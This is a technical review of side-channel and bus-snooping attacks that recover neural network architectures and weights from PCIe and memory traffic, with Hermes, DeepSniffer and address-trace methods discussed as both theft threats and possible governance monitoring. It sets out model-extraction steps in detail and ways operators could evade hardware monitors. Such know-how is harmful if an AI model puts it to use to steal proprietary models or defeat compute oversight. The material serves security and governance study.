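# Reconstructing neural network architectures from PCIe and memory-bus traffic

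## The links around an AI accelerator and what an observer can see on them

An AI accelerator is a processor for the large matrix calculations that make up a neural network. Most accelerators in use are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by NVIDIA. A general-purpose processor, the host CPU, sends the accelerator programs and data, and memory chips hold its working data. In a large system, it also exchanges partial results with other accelerators. All of this traffic passes over electrical links, and anyone who records it on one of them learns something about the computation. Security researchers have used such recordings to work out the structure of neural networks that their owners meant to keep secret, and in at least one case to copy an entire network. AI governance researchers have since begun to ask whether a regulator could use similar physical signals to check what a data centre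 is doing.

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them with stored numbers called weights, and passes its results, called activations, to one or more later layers. Training sets the weights, and inference is the use of the finished network. Bus snooping is the passive recording of a link with a probe or a protocol analyser. A side channel is information that leaks through the way a computation behaves, such as its timing, rather than through its intended output.

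### Where the links run

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) describe the basic layout in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*. PCIe, the standard link between a computer and its add-in cards, connects the CPU to the GPU. The CPU also has its own memory bus to host memory, and the GPU has one to device memory. In the machines they considered, the device memory was GDDR, a type of memory chip mounted next to the GPU on the card's circuit board. The wires between the GPU and these chips cross the board, so an attacker with the card in hand can try to probe them.

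Data-centre accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead. HBM stacks sit beside the processor inside the same package, so their connections never cross the circuit board. An attacker would have to get inside the package to reach them, which is much harder than clipping a probe to a board.

Accelerators also have links to one another, such as NVIDIA's NVLink. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the NVL72, a system with 72 GPUs in which NVLink connects every GPU to every other through dedicated switches, while network cards carry traffic to other racks over optical cables. The paper also gives rough speeds for the links of the H100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2022. The table compares these with the figures NVIDIA publishes for its current Rubin GPU, with the PCIe figure taken from an NVIDIA technical article.

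| Link | What it joins | Where it runs | H100 | Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCIe | Host and accelerator | Across the circuit board | 128 GB/s | 256 GB/s |
| NVLink-C2C | Host CPU and accelerator | Between chips on one board | none | 1.8 TB/s per CPU with two GPUs |
| NVLink | Accelerators | Across boards, through switches | 900 GB/s | 3 TB/s |
| HBM connections | Accelerator and its memory | Inside the package | about 3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |

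The table shows a growing gap in capacity between PCIe, the link most accessible to an observer, and HBM, the least accessible. HBM has about 23 times the capacity of PCIe on the H100 and 75 times on Rubin. On the newest systems, data can also reach the GPU without crossing PCIe. A Rubin GPU can exchange data with its CPU over NVLink-C2C, which is several times faster, so a tap on the PCIe link alone might miss most of what the host sends.

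### One inference request, from host to accelerator and back

Suppose a server runs an image classifier. Before it can classify an image, host software reads the weights from disk into host memory, and the machine copies them over PCIe into device memory. The weights normally stay there while the model is in service, so an observer on PCIe may see the largest transfer only once, at start-up.

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes this pattern for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. When a request arrives, the host copies the input to device memory, launches kernels, which are programs that run on the accelerator, and copies the output back. The kernels' code travels to the GPU over the same link as the data. To start a kernel, the driver software on the host sends the GPU a command with a header that gives the command's type and size and a data field that holds the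 values for the kernel to work on.

From that point most of the action moves to the device memory bus. A kernel reads the weights of its layer and the activations of the previous one, does its arithmetic, and writes new activations to device memory. A later kernel then reads those activations from the same addresses. This is a read-after-write dependency, and it gives away how the layers connect. In a simple chain, each layer reads what the layer before it has just written. In a network with shortcuts, some layer will also read a location that a kernel wrote many steps earlier. PCIe carries hardly any of this, only the launch commands and the notices of completion. At the end a short list of numbers, the classifier's scores, crosses PCIe back to the host. (A language model goes through this cycle again for each token, the word or word fragment that it produces.)

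A single layer usually runs as several kernels. Hu and colleagues report that one convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, can turn into more than ten kernels, and a typical network into 65 to 1,500. NVIDIA's software library has seven ways of carrying out a convolution and picks one while the program is running, so the same layer can leave different traces at different times. The GPU also keeps recently used data in on-chip caches, and reads served from a cache never appear on the memory bus.

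### What a PCIe packet holds

PCIe traffic travels in packets, each with a header and, if it carries data, a payload. *In-Network Memory Access* (2025), a paper on programmable network cards, gives the header as three or four 32-bit words and the maximum payload as 4,096 bytes. Zhu and colleagues give a maximum payload of 128 words, or 512 bytes. The two figures are compatible because the standard lets a machine use a limit below the maximum it permits. At 512 bytes per packet, 16 MiB of weights needs at least 32,768 packets.

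The header identifies the kind of operation, such as a memory read or a memory write, along with the amount of data and the device that made the request. A write is a single packet with both the target address and the data. A read takes two packets, a request with the address but no data and a completion with the data but not the full address. Both carry the same tag, a short number that an observer needs to match them. A GPU often fetches data from host memory by sending its own read requests, so much of the data sent to the accelerator arrives in completions. An observer who has lost the matching requests won't know where that data came from.

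Even when the payload is encrypted, an observer who can read the header can still see the operation, the length, the endpoints and often the address.

NVLink packets have a similar form. *NVBleed* (2025), a study of side channels between GPUs, describes them as having a header, some metadata and a payload of up to 256 bytes. NVIDIA had not documented the packet format of second-generation NVLink, so the researchers worked out the payload limit by sending transfers of different sizes and watching the GPU's traffic counters.

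### Architecture, weights and hyperparameters

An attack that "recovers the model" may recover the network's architecture, its weights, or both. The architecture consists of the network's layers, their types and dimensions, and the connections among them. Hu and colleagues also count details such as the stride of a convolution (how far the filter moves at each step) and the padding around the edges of the image. The weights are the numbers the network learned in training. Two networks with the same architecture can behave quite differently if their weights differ.

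Hyperparameters are the settings of the training process, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Zhu and colleagues define the term this way and include the number of passes through the data and the batch size among their examples, but they report recovering hyperparameters from inference traffic. Inference doesn't use a learning rate, so no recording of it could contain one. The claim makes sense only for settings that the forward computation uses, most of which are part of the architecture under Hu and colleagues' definition.

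### Three levels of visibility

How much an observer can learn depends mainly on how much of the traffic is readable. For example, a layer might turn 1,024 input numbers into 4,096 output numbers, with every number stored in four bytes. Its 1,024 × 4,096 weights then take up 16 MiB, its input 4 KiB and its output 16 KiB.

If the traffic is unencrypted, the observer can read all 4.2 million weights, the input and the kernel code. The Hermes attack by Zhu and colleagues uses unencrypted PCIe traffic in this way.

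An address trace gives the observer a time-ordered list of the locations read and written, but not their contents. Hu and colleagues assume an observer can get this much from the device memory bus. They record the type, address and time of each access, and note that encrypting the data would not stop them. In the example, the trace contains a 4 KiB read of data that an earlier kernel wrote, a 16 MiB read of data that no kernel wrote, and a 16 KiB write, with sizes I, W and O respectively. If the layer has m inputs and n outputs, with b bytes per number, then I = mb, O = nb and W = mnb, so I × O / W = b. Here b is 4, so m is 1,024 and n is 4,096.

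That calculation assumes one input at a time, but servers often process several together in a batch. For a batch of k inputs, the same ratio equals k²b, so a value of 4 could mean one input in four-byte numbers, or two inputs in one-byte numbers passing through a layer of 2,048 by 8,192. The trace alone isn't enough to tell which. On a real GPU, caches and layers that split into many kernels make this even harder.

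An observer with only link metadata sees the size, direction, timing and endpoints of transfers. On PCIe, this reveals little about the example layer. Its 16 MiB of weights cross the link once, probably in the middle of a longer stream that also contains the other layers' weights, and afterwards the layer produces only a few small messages with a pause before the next ones. Hu and colleagues use PCIe to obtain the sizes of memory copies and the times at which kernels start and finish, but this assumes that the observer can tell a launch command from other small packets, which is a guess when only sizes and times are available. Metadata can also be too coarse to show individual transfers. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of the GPU's built-in counters once per second, and the two that covered PCIe gave only the average traffic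 rate in each direction over that second.

The same observer may see more on one link than on another. For example, encrypting PCIe traffic does not by itself protect data on the GDDR bus between the GPU and its memory.

### Three tasks and two observers

The easiest question for an observer to answer is whether an accelerator is training a network or running inference. Both involve a forward pass, but a training step adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found the optimizer update particularly recognisable in a GPU's power draw. There is reason to expect some trace in the traffic on its links too, because the update has to read and rewrite every weight under training. When many accelerators share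 the work, they also have to combine their corrections through a coordinated exchange called a collective operation. On a single GPU, however, nearly all of this extra traffic can stay in device memory, where an observer on PCIe cannot see it.

Recognising a known model is harder. The observer needs a library of reference recordings and has to find the one that matches. The closest published example that Rahman and Tajdari discuss is WAVE, which distinguishes families of inference workloads but uses performance counters inside the GPU rather than link traffic. If a model isn't in the library, it has no correct match, but the nearest entry may still look convincing. A retrained copy of a known model with the same architecture can also move the same amounts of data in the same order as the original, so sizes and timing may not distinguish the two.

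Reconstructing an unknown architecture is the hardest of the three tasks because the observer has no library of known models to match against. By a rough count, it also requires the most information. Distinguishing training from inference takes one bit, and picking one model out of a thousand takes about ten. Hu and colleagues consider seven types of layer, so the sequence of types in a 50-layer network could take up to 140 bits, before counting any dimensions or connections. The real figure is lower because people don't stack layers at random, and their attack relies on that regularity. This ranking of difficulty also assumes that nobody is trying to mislead the observer. Telling training from inference can be very hard if the operator is disguising one as the other.

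The literature describes two kinds of observer. The first is a thief of intellectual property, such as a customer who has bought a machine containing a licensed model and wants the model without the licence. This observer has the hardware, wants the architecture and preferably the weights, and needs to succeed only once. The second is a governance monitor, who acts for a regulator or the parties to an international agreement and watches hardware that someone else operates. Rahman and Tajdari treat whether a GPU is being used for training as the basic question for such a monitor.

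*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed monitor called a guarantee processor. This auditable processor would sit between an AI chip and the rest of the world, with access to the data and instructions that pass in and out. It would check whether the chip's use complies with agreed rules, and could certify the result without disclosing the workload.

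## Recovering whole models from unencrypted PCIe traffic

An observer who can read everything on the PCIe link can copy an entire neural network. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this with the Hermes attack, presented at USENIX Security in August 2021. They placed a commercial protocol analyser between a computer and its GPU, recorded the traffic while a network classified a single image, and rebuilt the network, including its weights, from the recording.

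The assumed attacker is a licensed customer who wants to stop paying the annual fee. The vendor may have encrypted the disk and locked down the host software, but the customer can open the case and attach a PCIe analyser to read the traffic between the host and the GPU, which is in plaintext. The attacker knows nothing about the model in advance.

### Why a plaintext recording is hard to read

PCIe traffic doesn't contain everything the attacker wants, even if they capture every byte. For example, the type of a layer never crosses the link, because software on the CPU translates an operation such as convolution into a series of GPU commands first. NVIDIA doesn't document the format of these commands, and the driver and CUDA software are closed source.

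The packets also arrive out of order, and nearly all of them are useless to the attacker. When a small network classified one image on the oldest of the test GPUs, the recording contained 1,077,756 data packets, of which about 20,000 were useful. Across their experiments, Zhu and colleagues put the useful share at 1% to 2%. They think much of the rest is initialisation and synchronisation.

They therefore split the work into an offline phase, in which they studied networks they already knew, and an online phase, in which they recorded the victim's PCIe traffic.

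### Building a dictionary from known networks

Zhu and colleagues learned the command format by running their own programs. They copied data with a recognisable pattern between host and GPU, then searched the recorded traffic for that pattern to see what a copy command looks like. They worked out the launch command in the same way, by repeatedly launching kernels with arguments they had chosen.

They then linked kernels to layer types. Different types of layer use different kernels, and a kernel's code has to cross PCIe before it can run. Each launch command contains the code's address in GPU memory, so an observer can find the earlier transfer that wrote to that address and read the code from it. Repeating this for every launch gives a list of kernels in the order they ran. For a known network, NVIDIA's profiling tool gives a matching list with names. Lining up the two lists produces a dictionary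 from kernel code to layer type.

The dictionary works on networks outside the original set because most software gets its kernels from the same few libraries. A convolution in a company's secret model is likely to run the same NVIDIA code as a convolution in a public one.

The launch commands also contain settings such as the stride of a convolution, but as unlabeled numbers. Known networks also helped identify these settings. If the stride is known to be 2, the researcher can look for a 2 in the command and record its position for later use.

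### From packets to a network

Once the dictionary is ready, the attacker records the victim's PCIe traffic and first puts the packets in order. Replies to the GPU's read requests can arrive out of order, but the requests are in the right order, and so are the pieces of each reply. Zhu and colleagues used tags to match each reply to its request, then sorted the replies by the order of the requests.

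The next step is to remove unrelated packets, which are mixed in with the thousands that a large transfer can take. Successive pieces of a transfer usually go to successive addresses, so a packet that breaks the sequence probably doesn't belong. But some breaks occur within the transfer itself, because a block of memory that looks continuous to a program can occupy several separate areas of physical memory. As a heuristic, Zhu and colleagues looked a limited distance ahead at each break for a packet that continued the sequence. If they found one, they discarded everything in between, and if they didn't, they accepted the jump. They stopped when they had collected as many bytes as the command's header specified.

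The attacker can draw a data-flow graph from the remaining sequence of copy and launch commands. Each kernel launch becomes a node. The launch command gives the addresses the kernel reads from and writes to, so the attacker draws an edge between two kernels when one reads what the other has written. An observer could find the same read-after-write dependency on the memory bus, but here it comes from the arguments of PCIe commands. The attacker has to allow for addresses that don't always match exactly, since a kernel may start reading partway through a block or use a copy of it. The attacker then looks up each kernel in the dictionary to turn the graph into an architecture.

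Most of the dimensions come from the launch arguments. A few other details can be inferred from whether a particular kernel runs. For example, if the kernel that adds a bias (a constant added to each output) runs after a convolution, the layer has a bias.

### Finding the weights

The weights cross the link as plain numbers, but so do the input image and much other data. The kernel that computes a layer often doesn't read the weights from the address where the host sent them, because the software first copies them elsewhere in GPU memory.

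Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by tracing backwards. They started from the kernel that does the arithmetic and noted the address it reads from. They then found the command that had copied data to that address, and from it the PCIe transfer that had brought the data to the GPU. In larger networks the software reuses addresses, so the same address can hold different layers' weights at different times. Zhu and colleagues therefore also tracked when each piece of data was valid.

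Very large blocks of weights posed another problem. The software sends these with a different type of command, whose header doesn't include the size. The attacker has to calculate the size from the architecture. For a convolutional layer, the formula is:

number of weights = kernel width × kernel height × input channels × output channels

"Kernel" here means the small filter that slides across the image, not a GPU program. There is also one bias per output channel. The later layers of VGG16, one of the networks in the experiment, use 3 × 3 filters with 512 input and 512 output channels. Such a layer has 3 × 3 × 512 × 512 = 2,359,296 weights, which take up 9 MiB at four bytes each. A fully connected layer, in which every input feeds every output, has inputs × outputs weights.

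The formula can't be reversed to identify a layer from the size of its weights. A fully connected layer with 1,536 inputs and 1,536 outputs also has 2,359,296 weights, so an observer who saw only a 9 MiB transfer couldn't tell whether it belonged to that layer or to the convolution. Zhu and colleagues could use the formula because they had already read the layer's type and dimensions from the launch commands.

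### The experiment and its results

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on three NVIDIA consumer cards, the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti, one at a time over PCIe 3.0. The target models were three public image classifiers: a small network for the handwritten digits in MNIST, and versions of VGG16 and ResNet-20 for the 32 × 32 pixel photographs in CIFAR-10. ResNet-20 has shortcuts between layers, while the other two are simple chains. Each recording captured the model classifying one image. The table gives ranges across the three cards.

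| | MNIST network | VGG16 | ResNet-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 8 | 60 | 72 |
| Weights and biases | 544,522 | 15,001,418 | 274,442 |
| Launch commands | 139–216 | 628–903 | 886–1,011 |
| Completion packets (millions) | 1.1–3.0 | 2.6–4.3 | 1.0–2.7 |
| Time to reconstruct (minutes) | 5–11 | 11–17 | 6–10 |
| Accuracy of the original | 98.25% | 93.59% | 91.45% |
| Accuracy of the copy | 98.25% | 93.59% | 91.45% |

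In all nine comparisons, across three cards, the copy had exactly the same accuracy as its original on 10,000 test images. This is strong evidence that the weights are equal, because the attack copies them instead of estimating them, and a badly misread layer would almost certainly have changed the accuracy. It doesn't strictly prove it, since two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different images.

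Zhu and colleagues built the dictionary from other networks and treated the victims as unknown, so the experiment tested whether the attack could reconstruct a model rather than just recognize one. But because all three victims consist of standard layers, the results show only that the attack can recover a new arrangement of familiar layers, not how it handles unfamiliar ones.

An observer who can't read the packets could still learn something from the traffic counts. VGG16 has 55 times as many weights as ResNet-20, but on the two newer cards it produced only about a quarter more completion packets. Most of the traffic in these recordings had little to do with the size of the model. The number of launch commands is more informative, but it indicates depth rather than size. ResNet-20 has the fewest weights of the three models and needed the most launches.

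### What the attack misses

The copies differed from the originals in two harmless ways. They had no dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a network during training and do nothing during inference. Also, every activation function, the simple non-linear step that often follows a layer, appeared as a separate layer, even where the original defined it as a setting of the previous layer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the copies also lack training settings such as the learning rate.

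The recording must also include the model loading, because that is when the weights cross the link. A recording started later would contain launch commands but no weights. This is not a great obstacle to an attacker, who will usually have to switch the machine off to fit the analyser, so the model will have to load again afterwards.

Model size was a more serious limit. The analyser had 8 GB of memory, half for each direction of traffic. A version of VGG16 trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, takes up only about 500 MB, but PCIe and the GPU add so much metadata that its traffic towards the GPU slightly exceeded the 4 GB available, roughly eight times the size of the model. Zhu and colleagues proposed using an analyser with 64 GB, or making several recordings that each start some layers further on and joining the results. If the eightfold overhead held and the 64 GB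 were split in the same way, the larger analyser could handle a model of about 4 GB, whereas a language model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. The overhead would probably be proportionally smaller for large models, though, because much of the traffic was the same for every model.

The attack also depends on the dictionary. A new generation of GPUs can bring new command formats and kernel code, and a different machine-learning framework may build the same layer from different kernels. Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker can repeat the offline phase, which is true for software the attacker can obtain and run but less convincing when a company writes its own kernels. An unknown kernel and its code would still appear in the graph, but the attacker would have to work out by hand what it does. Layers that run on the CPU wouldn't appear in the graph.

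### Later work

No one appears to have published a repeat of the physical capture on newer hardware. The closest attempt is in *CloakLM*, where Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) tested a defence against Hermes. They emulated the attack because a full reproduction would have needed custom snooping hardware. They used software to log the order, size and time of every transfer between host and GPU, then generated the corresponding PCIe packets from the log. From these packets they recovered a small two-class image classifier. When they loaded the layers in a random order, the recovered network's accuracy fell from about 0.9 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

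This defence probably wouldn't stop the original attack. Jain and colleagues say Hermes relies on layers arriving in the order the network uses them, but Zhu and colleagues didn't need that assumption. They could read from the launch commands which addresses each kernel uses, and trace those addresses back to the weights wherever the software had put them. Shuffling should work against an observer who sees the transfers but can't read the launch commands. It also adds almost no overhead for the operator, which makes it a problem for a monitor who hopes to infer a model's structure from the order of its transfers.

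Jain and colleagues also tested dummy traffic, which raised the data rate on the link to about 30 GB/s while the model was loading. At that rate, an 8 GB buffer would fill in roughly a quarter of a second.

They also point out that software for serving current language models often uses CUDA Graphs, a feature that records a sequence of kernels once and then replays it as a unit. The host no longer launches the kernels one by one, so the traffic during normal operation doesn't reveal their order. They didn't measure this, and it may not apply to someone who records traffic from the start, since the host has to send the sequence to the GPU at some point.

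Extending the method to other links would require other equipment. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, suggests that NVLink analysers may be hard to obtain because the technology is proprietary, though the writer is only assuming this. Some recent physical attacks don't tap a link. For instance, ModelSpy (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recovers architectures from the electromagnetic signals that a GPU gives off.

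### The objection that Hermes is an overt channel

Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection in *DeepSteal*, which presented its own attack as the first hardware side channel to reveal weights in any detail. The attack uses rowhammer, in which a program accesses certain rows of memory so intensively that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Whether a bit flips depends on the data stored next to it, so an attacker can infer a victim's data from the flips. The attack recovered part of a network's weights this way.

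Hermes had already recovered all of the weights, so Rakin and colleagues had to explain why they discounted it. In a footnote to their preprint, they called it "essentially an overt channel" that encryption can close. A later version is milder and includes PCIe snooping among the physical side channels that have recovered weights. It objects that snooping requires physical access to the machine, which a remote attacker of a cloud service doesn't have.

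The footnote is right that Hermes isn't a side channel, because Hermes reads the information itself. The hard part was decoding an undocumented format, and anyone with NVIDIA's internal documentation could have skipped much of that work. The footnote is also right that encryption would defeat the attack at every stage, because the attacker needs the contents of packets to identify the kernels, find their inputs and outputs, and copy the weights. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) also lists encryption as a possible defence.

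Zhu and colleagues put encryption first among the countermeasures, but noted that ordinary GPUs of the time couldn't do it. Their other suggestions were weaker, because disguising the commands or changing their format would only make decoding harder, and moving layers to the CPU would slow the model down considerably.

NVIDIA has since added confidential computing, which can encrypt PCIe transfers, starting with the Hopper generation examined in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). The operator has to turn the feature on, so PCIe traffic can still travel in plaintext. Jain and colleagues write that the feature adds about 10% to 20% to latency and that most inference runs without it for this reason, but they don't give a figure for the share that does.

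### What a monitor could learn from plaintext

Hermes is best read as an upper bound on what a governance monitor could learn from PCIe traffic. With plaintext traffic, a recording that begins before the model loads, and a dictionary that covers the operator's software, a monitor could in principle recover both the architecture and the weights of a model in service. Recognising a known model would be simpler because the monitor could compare the weights directly, which would also distinguish a retrained copy from the original.

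A monitor might be able to recognise a workload without reconstructing the model. Georgakas (2024), in *PCIe monitoring for secure code execution in heterogeneous system architectures*, built a device that detects cryptocurrency miners, which intruders sometimes run on other people's GPUs. It compares the code being sent to the accelerator with a list of instruction patterns typical of miners and raises an alarm if it finds a match. The same approach could in principle flag kernels used only in training. So far, however, the evidence comes from a simplified set-up with one programmable circuit board in place of the CPU and another in place of the GPU, so the device was not tested against the noise and undocumented commands of a real NVIDIA card.

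Zhu and colleagues recorded only inference, so their experiment doesn't show whether the method can tell training from inference. It probably can, because the backward pass and the optimizer update involve operations that inference doesn't need, and a dictionary built from known training runs could include the kernels for those operations.

Recovering the weights of a model in training would be harder, even with all traffic unencrypted. On a single GPU, the updated weights cross PCIe only when the host copies them out, for example to save a checkpoint. Between checkpoints, someone monitoring the link could tell that a model was training and identify its architecture, but the recorded weights would be out of date.

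## Recovering layer structure from memory addresses

Encryption stops the Hermes attack, but on a memory bus it usually leaves the addresses readable, because the memory chips use them to locate data. An observer can therefore still record an address trace. Hua, Zhang and Suh showed in *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-Channel Information Leaks* (2018) that such a trace can come close to revealing a network's whole architecture.

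### How reads and writes mark the layers

Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe how Hua and colleagues used read-after-write dependencies to find the layer boundaries in an accelerator that runs a network one layer at a time. When the accelerator begins reading a memory block it has just written, a new layer has started.

Whether the accelerator reads or writes an address also helps separate the types of data. During inference, it reads the weights but never writes them. It reads a layer's input at the start and writes the layer's output. The weights, input and output each normally occupy a contiguous block of memory, so the range of addresses gives the size of each.

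The same dependencies reveal shortcut connections. If layer 1 writes block A, layer 2 reads A and writes block B, and layer 3 reads both A and B, then layer 3 must take input from both earlier layers.

*NeuroPlug* (2024), a proposed defence against such attacks, groups the information they use into four types: the number of accesses, the distance between a write and the read that follows it, the time taken, and the volume of data.

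### Solving for the dimensions

The block sizes limit the layer's possible dimensions. Suppose an observer finds a layer that reads an input of 227 × 227 × 3 values, writes 290,400 values and uses 34,848 weights. The input is probably a colour image with red, green and blue channels. A fully connected layer of this size would need about 45 billion weights, so this one must be a convolution.

Let K be the width of the filter, or kernel, and let C be the number of output channels and w the width of the output. If the filter and output are square, and we leave out biases, the two counts give:

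weights: K² × 3 × C = 34,848, so K² × C = 11,616

outputs: w² × C = 290,400

Dividing the second equation by the first gives w² / K² = 25, so w = 5K. Since C must be a whole number, K² must divide 11,616, so the kernel width K can only be 1, 2, 4, 11, 22 or 44.

The output width also depends on the stride and padding:

output width = floor((input width + 2 × padding − kernel width) / stride) + 1

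The stride is normally no larger than the kernel, because otherwise the filter would skip parts of the image. This rules out the three smallest kernel widths. For example, a kernel of width 4 would need an output of width 20, but with a stride of 4 or less the output is at least 56 wide. The other three fit, with the following settings if the padding is smaller than the kernel.

| Kernel width | Output channels | Output width | Stride | Padding | Multiplications |
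| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 96 | 55 | 4 | 0 or 1 | 105 million |
| 22 | 24 | 110 | 2 | 7 | 422 million |
| 44 | 6 | 220 | 1 | 18 | 1.69 billion |

All three layers read and write exactly the same amounts of data, so the observer needs another way to choose between them, such as design habits. Designers usually pick odd kernel widths, which give the filter a central pixel, and seldom use very wide kernels. Only a width of 11 fits both habits, and it is correct. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) gives the same input, weight and output sizes for the first layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. That layer has 96 filters of width 11, a stride of 4 and no padding. The sizes alone don't determine the padding, because a padding of either 0 or 1 gives an output width of 55 after rounding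 down.

Habits are less reliable if the operator knows that someone is watching, because the operator could choose a kernel of width 22. Timing provides a separate check, because the layer with a 22-wide kernel needs four times as many multiplications as the one with an 11-wide kernel, and the one with a 44-wide kernel needs sixteen times as many. Mohammadi and colleagues report that Hua and colleagues also measured how long each layer took and discarded candidates whose amount of arithmetic didn't match that time. This works best when layers spend most of their time on arithmetic rather than waiting for memory.

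### How many candidates remain

The ambiguities multiply across a whole network, and Hua and colleagues ended up with 24 possible structures for AlexNet. Their observer had less information than the one in the example, because the accelerator wrote only pooled outputs to memory. It combined each convolution with the pooling step after it, which shrinks the image by summarising small patches.

The first layer had two possible configurations, both with a kernel width of 11 but with different padding and pooling. The second layer could have had 256 filters of width 5 or 64 filters of width 10, and either would use 614,400 weights and write 43,264 values. The choice for the second layer also determined the third. The fourth layer had one option and the fifth had six, which gives 2 × 2 × 1 × 6 = 24 possible structures for the whole network.

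An attacker can train all 24 candidate structures and keep the most accurate. The candidates classified between 46.5% and 58.8% of test images correctly. The true AlexNet structure scored 57.3%, and three others did better. Accuracy is therefore a good way to find a useful network, but it doesn't reliably identify the original. That might not matter to someone stealing a model, but it would matter to a monitor who wants to know which network is running.

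Even a deep network can leave few candidates if the attacker assumes that its modules are identical. SqueezeNet, a later image classifier, consists mostly of eight similar modules, and its shortcuts appeared as read-after-write dependencies between non-adjacent layers. There were too many valid combinations to train them all, but only nine remained when Hua and colleagues assumed that all eight modules had the same structure. These nine differed widely in accuracy after only three passes through the training data, compared with about 70 passes for SqueezeNet's full training.

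These results come from a purpose-built accelerator, which is an easier target than a GPU. Hu and colleagues describe it as a customised design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. The method also relies on all the weights and activations crossing the memory bus, which lets the observer measure the full size of each block.

### Weights from skipped zeros

Block sizes show how many weights a layer has but not their values. Hua and colleagues found that some information about the values also leaks if the accelerator skips zeros.

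Many networks follow a layer with ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This can turn a large share of the activations into zeros, and some accelerators save bandwidth by not writing those zeros to memory. An observer can then work out from the number of writes how many outputs were zero.

If an accelerator writes only nonzero outputs to memory, an attacker who can choose the network's input can measure a weight relative to the bias. In the simplest case, the attacker sets one input pixel to x and the rest to zero. An output that depends on this pixel through a single weight v equals vx + b before ReLU, where b is the bias. The attacker changes x gradually until an extra write appears or disappears. At that point vx + b = 0, so v/b = −1/x. If the change happens at x = 0.5, the weight is −2 times the bias.

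Repeating this for other pixels gives the filter's weights as multiples of its bias. The attacker still lacks the actual weights but has learned far more than the architecture alone. The attacker needs to see only the writes, but must also choose the accelerator's inputs, which passive snooping doesn't allow. An accelerator that writes every value, including zeros, doesn't leak its weights this way.

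### Dataflow and sparse accelerators

Weerasena and Mishra removed the remaining ambiguity by observing traffic inside the chip. They studied dataflow accelerators, in which small processing elements pass values directly to one another rather than fetching every value from memory. Their attacker counts the reads and writes between these elements and an on-chip buffer in each cycle.

In one common design, each processing element finishes one output value before starting the next. The accelerator reads one weight per cycle, so the number of cycles before the first output appears equals the number of weights used to compute it. For the first layer of AlexNet this number was 363, which is 11² × 3, so the kernel width must be 11. Widths of 22 and 44 would have taken 1,452 and 5,808 cycles. The observer can determine the width without assuming anything about design habits. The stride follows from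 the gap between the first two weight addresses.

Weerasena and Mishra recovered a single, correct structure for each of four image networks: LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2. They did this in simulations of six accelerator configurations and then on a small FPGA board with two of those configurations, running each test ten times. For comparison, they cite Hua and colleagues, who had narrowed AlexNet to 24 possible structures.

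This attack requires much more access than a probe on a circuit board provides. The attacker has to know the accelerator's design and the size of the first input, and has to see signals that never leave the chip. On the FPGA, Weerasena and Mishra observed these signals by adding hidden monitoring circuits to the accelerator. Such an attacker might be someone who tampered with the chip during design or manufacture. Weerasena and Mishra also say their method doesn't directly apply to sparse layers.

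Sparse accelerators save work by skipping zero weights and activations. The size equations no longer hold, because the amount of data depends on how many values are zero as well as on the layer's dimensions. HuffDuff, an attack on these accelerators, uses the edges of the image instead. According to *SparseLock* (2023), part of the filter extends past the edge and contributes nothing to the output there, so the number of non-zero values differs between the border and the centre. The accelerator also does fewer multiplications at the edge, which affects its timing.

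If the padding keeps the image the same size, a filter of odd width K extends past the edge at (K − 1) / 2 positions on each side. A filter of width 3 therefore affects a border one value wide, and a filter of width 11 affects a border five values wide.

### Why GPUs needed a different method

The attack by Hua and colleagues needs the full size of each block, but a GPU's caches can hide it. One layer can also use many kernels (GPU programs), so the observer doesn't know where one layer stops and the next starts.

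*DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang et al., 2020; preprint 2019) first worked out the sequence of layer types from rough measurements, then the connections, and finally the dimensions. Because the dimensions came last, errors in them couldn't ruin the rest of the reconstruction.

For each kernel, they used five features:

- its execution time, from the launch and completion messages on PCIe
- the volume of data it reads from device memory
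- the volume it writes
- the ratio of its input to its output, counting the previous kernel's writes as the input
- its dependency distance, meaning how many kernels back it has to go for the oldest data it reads

In a simple chain the dependency distance is short. It is longer where a shortcut rejoins the main path.

These features alone are often not enough to identify a kernel. For example, ReLU and batch normalisation, which rescales the activations, both write about as much data as they read. When Hu and colleagues classified each kernel in isolation, they got about 30% wrong on average and more than 50% in deep networks.

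### Borrowing from speech recognition

In DeepSniffer, identifying layers from kernels is like recognising words from sounds. A kernel may be ambiguous by itself, as a short sound may be, but the surrounding layers limit what it could be. Some layer sequences are more likely than others. A convolution often comes before batch normalisation and ReLU, but a fully connected layer rarely comes straight after a convolution, because two linear steps in a row can do no more than one.

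Hu and colleagues used a standard speech-recognition model to infer the sequence of layers from the sequence of kernels. For every kernel, an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information along a sequence, estimates the probability of each of seven layer types. A CTC decoder then searches for the most probable sequence of layers overall. It can merge repeated labels, so ten kernels in a row can become one convolution. The training data has to list the layers in order, but it doesn't have to specify which kernels belong to each one.

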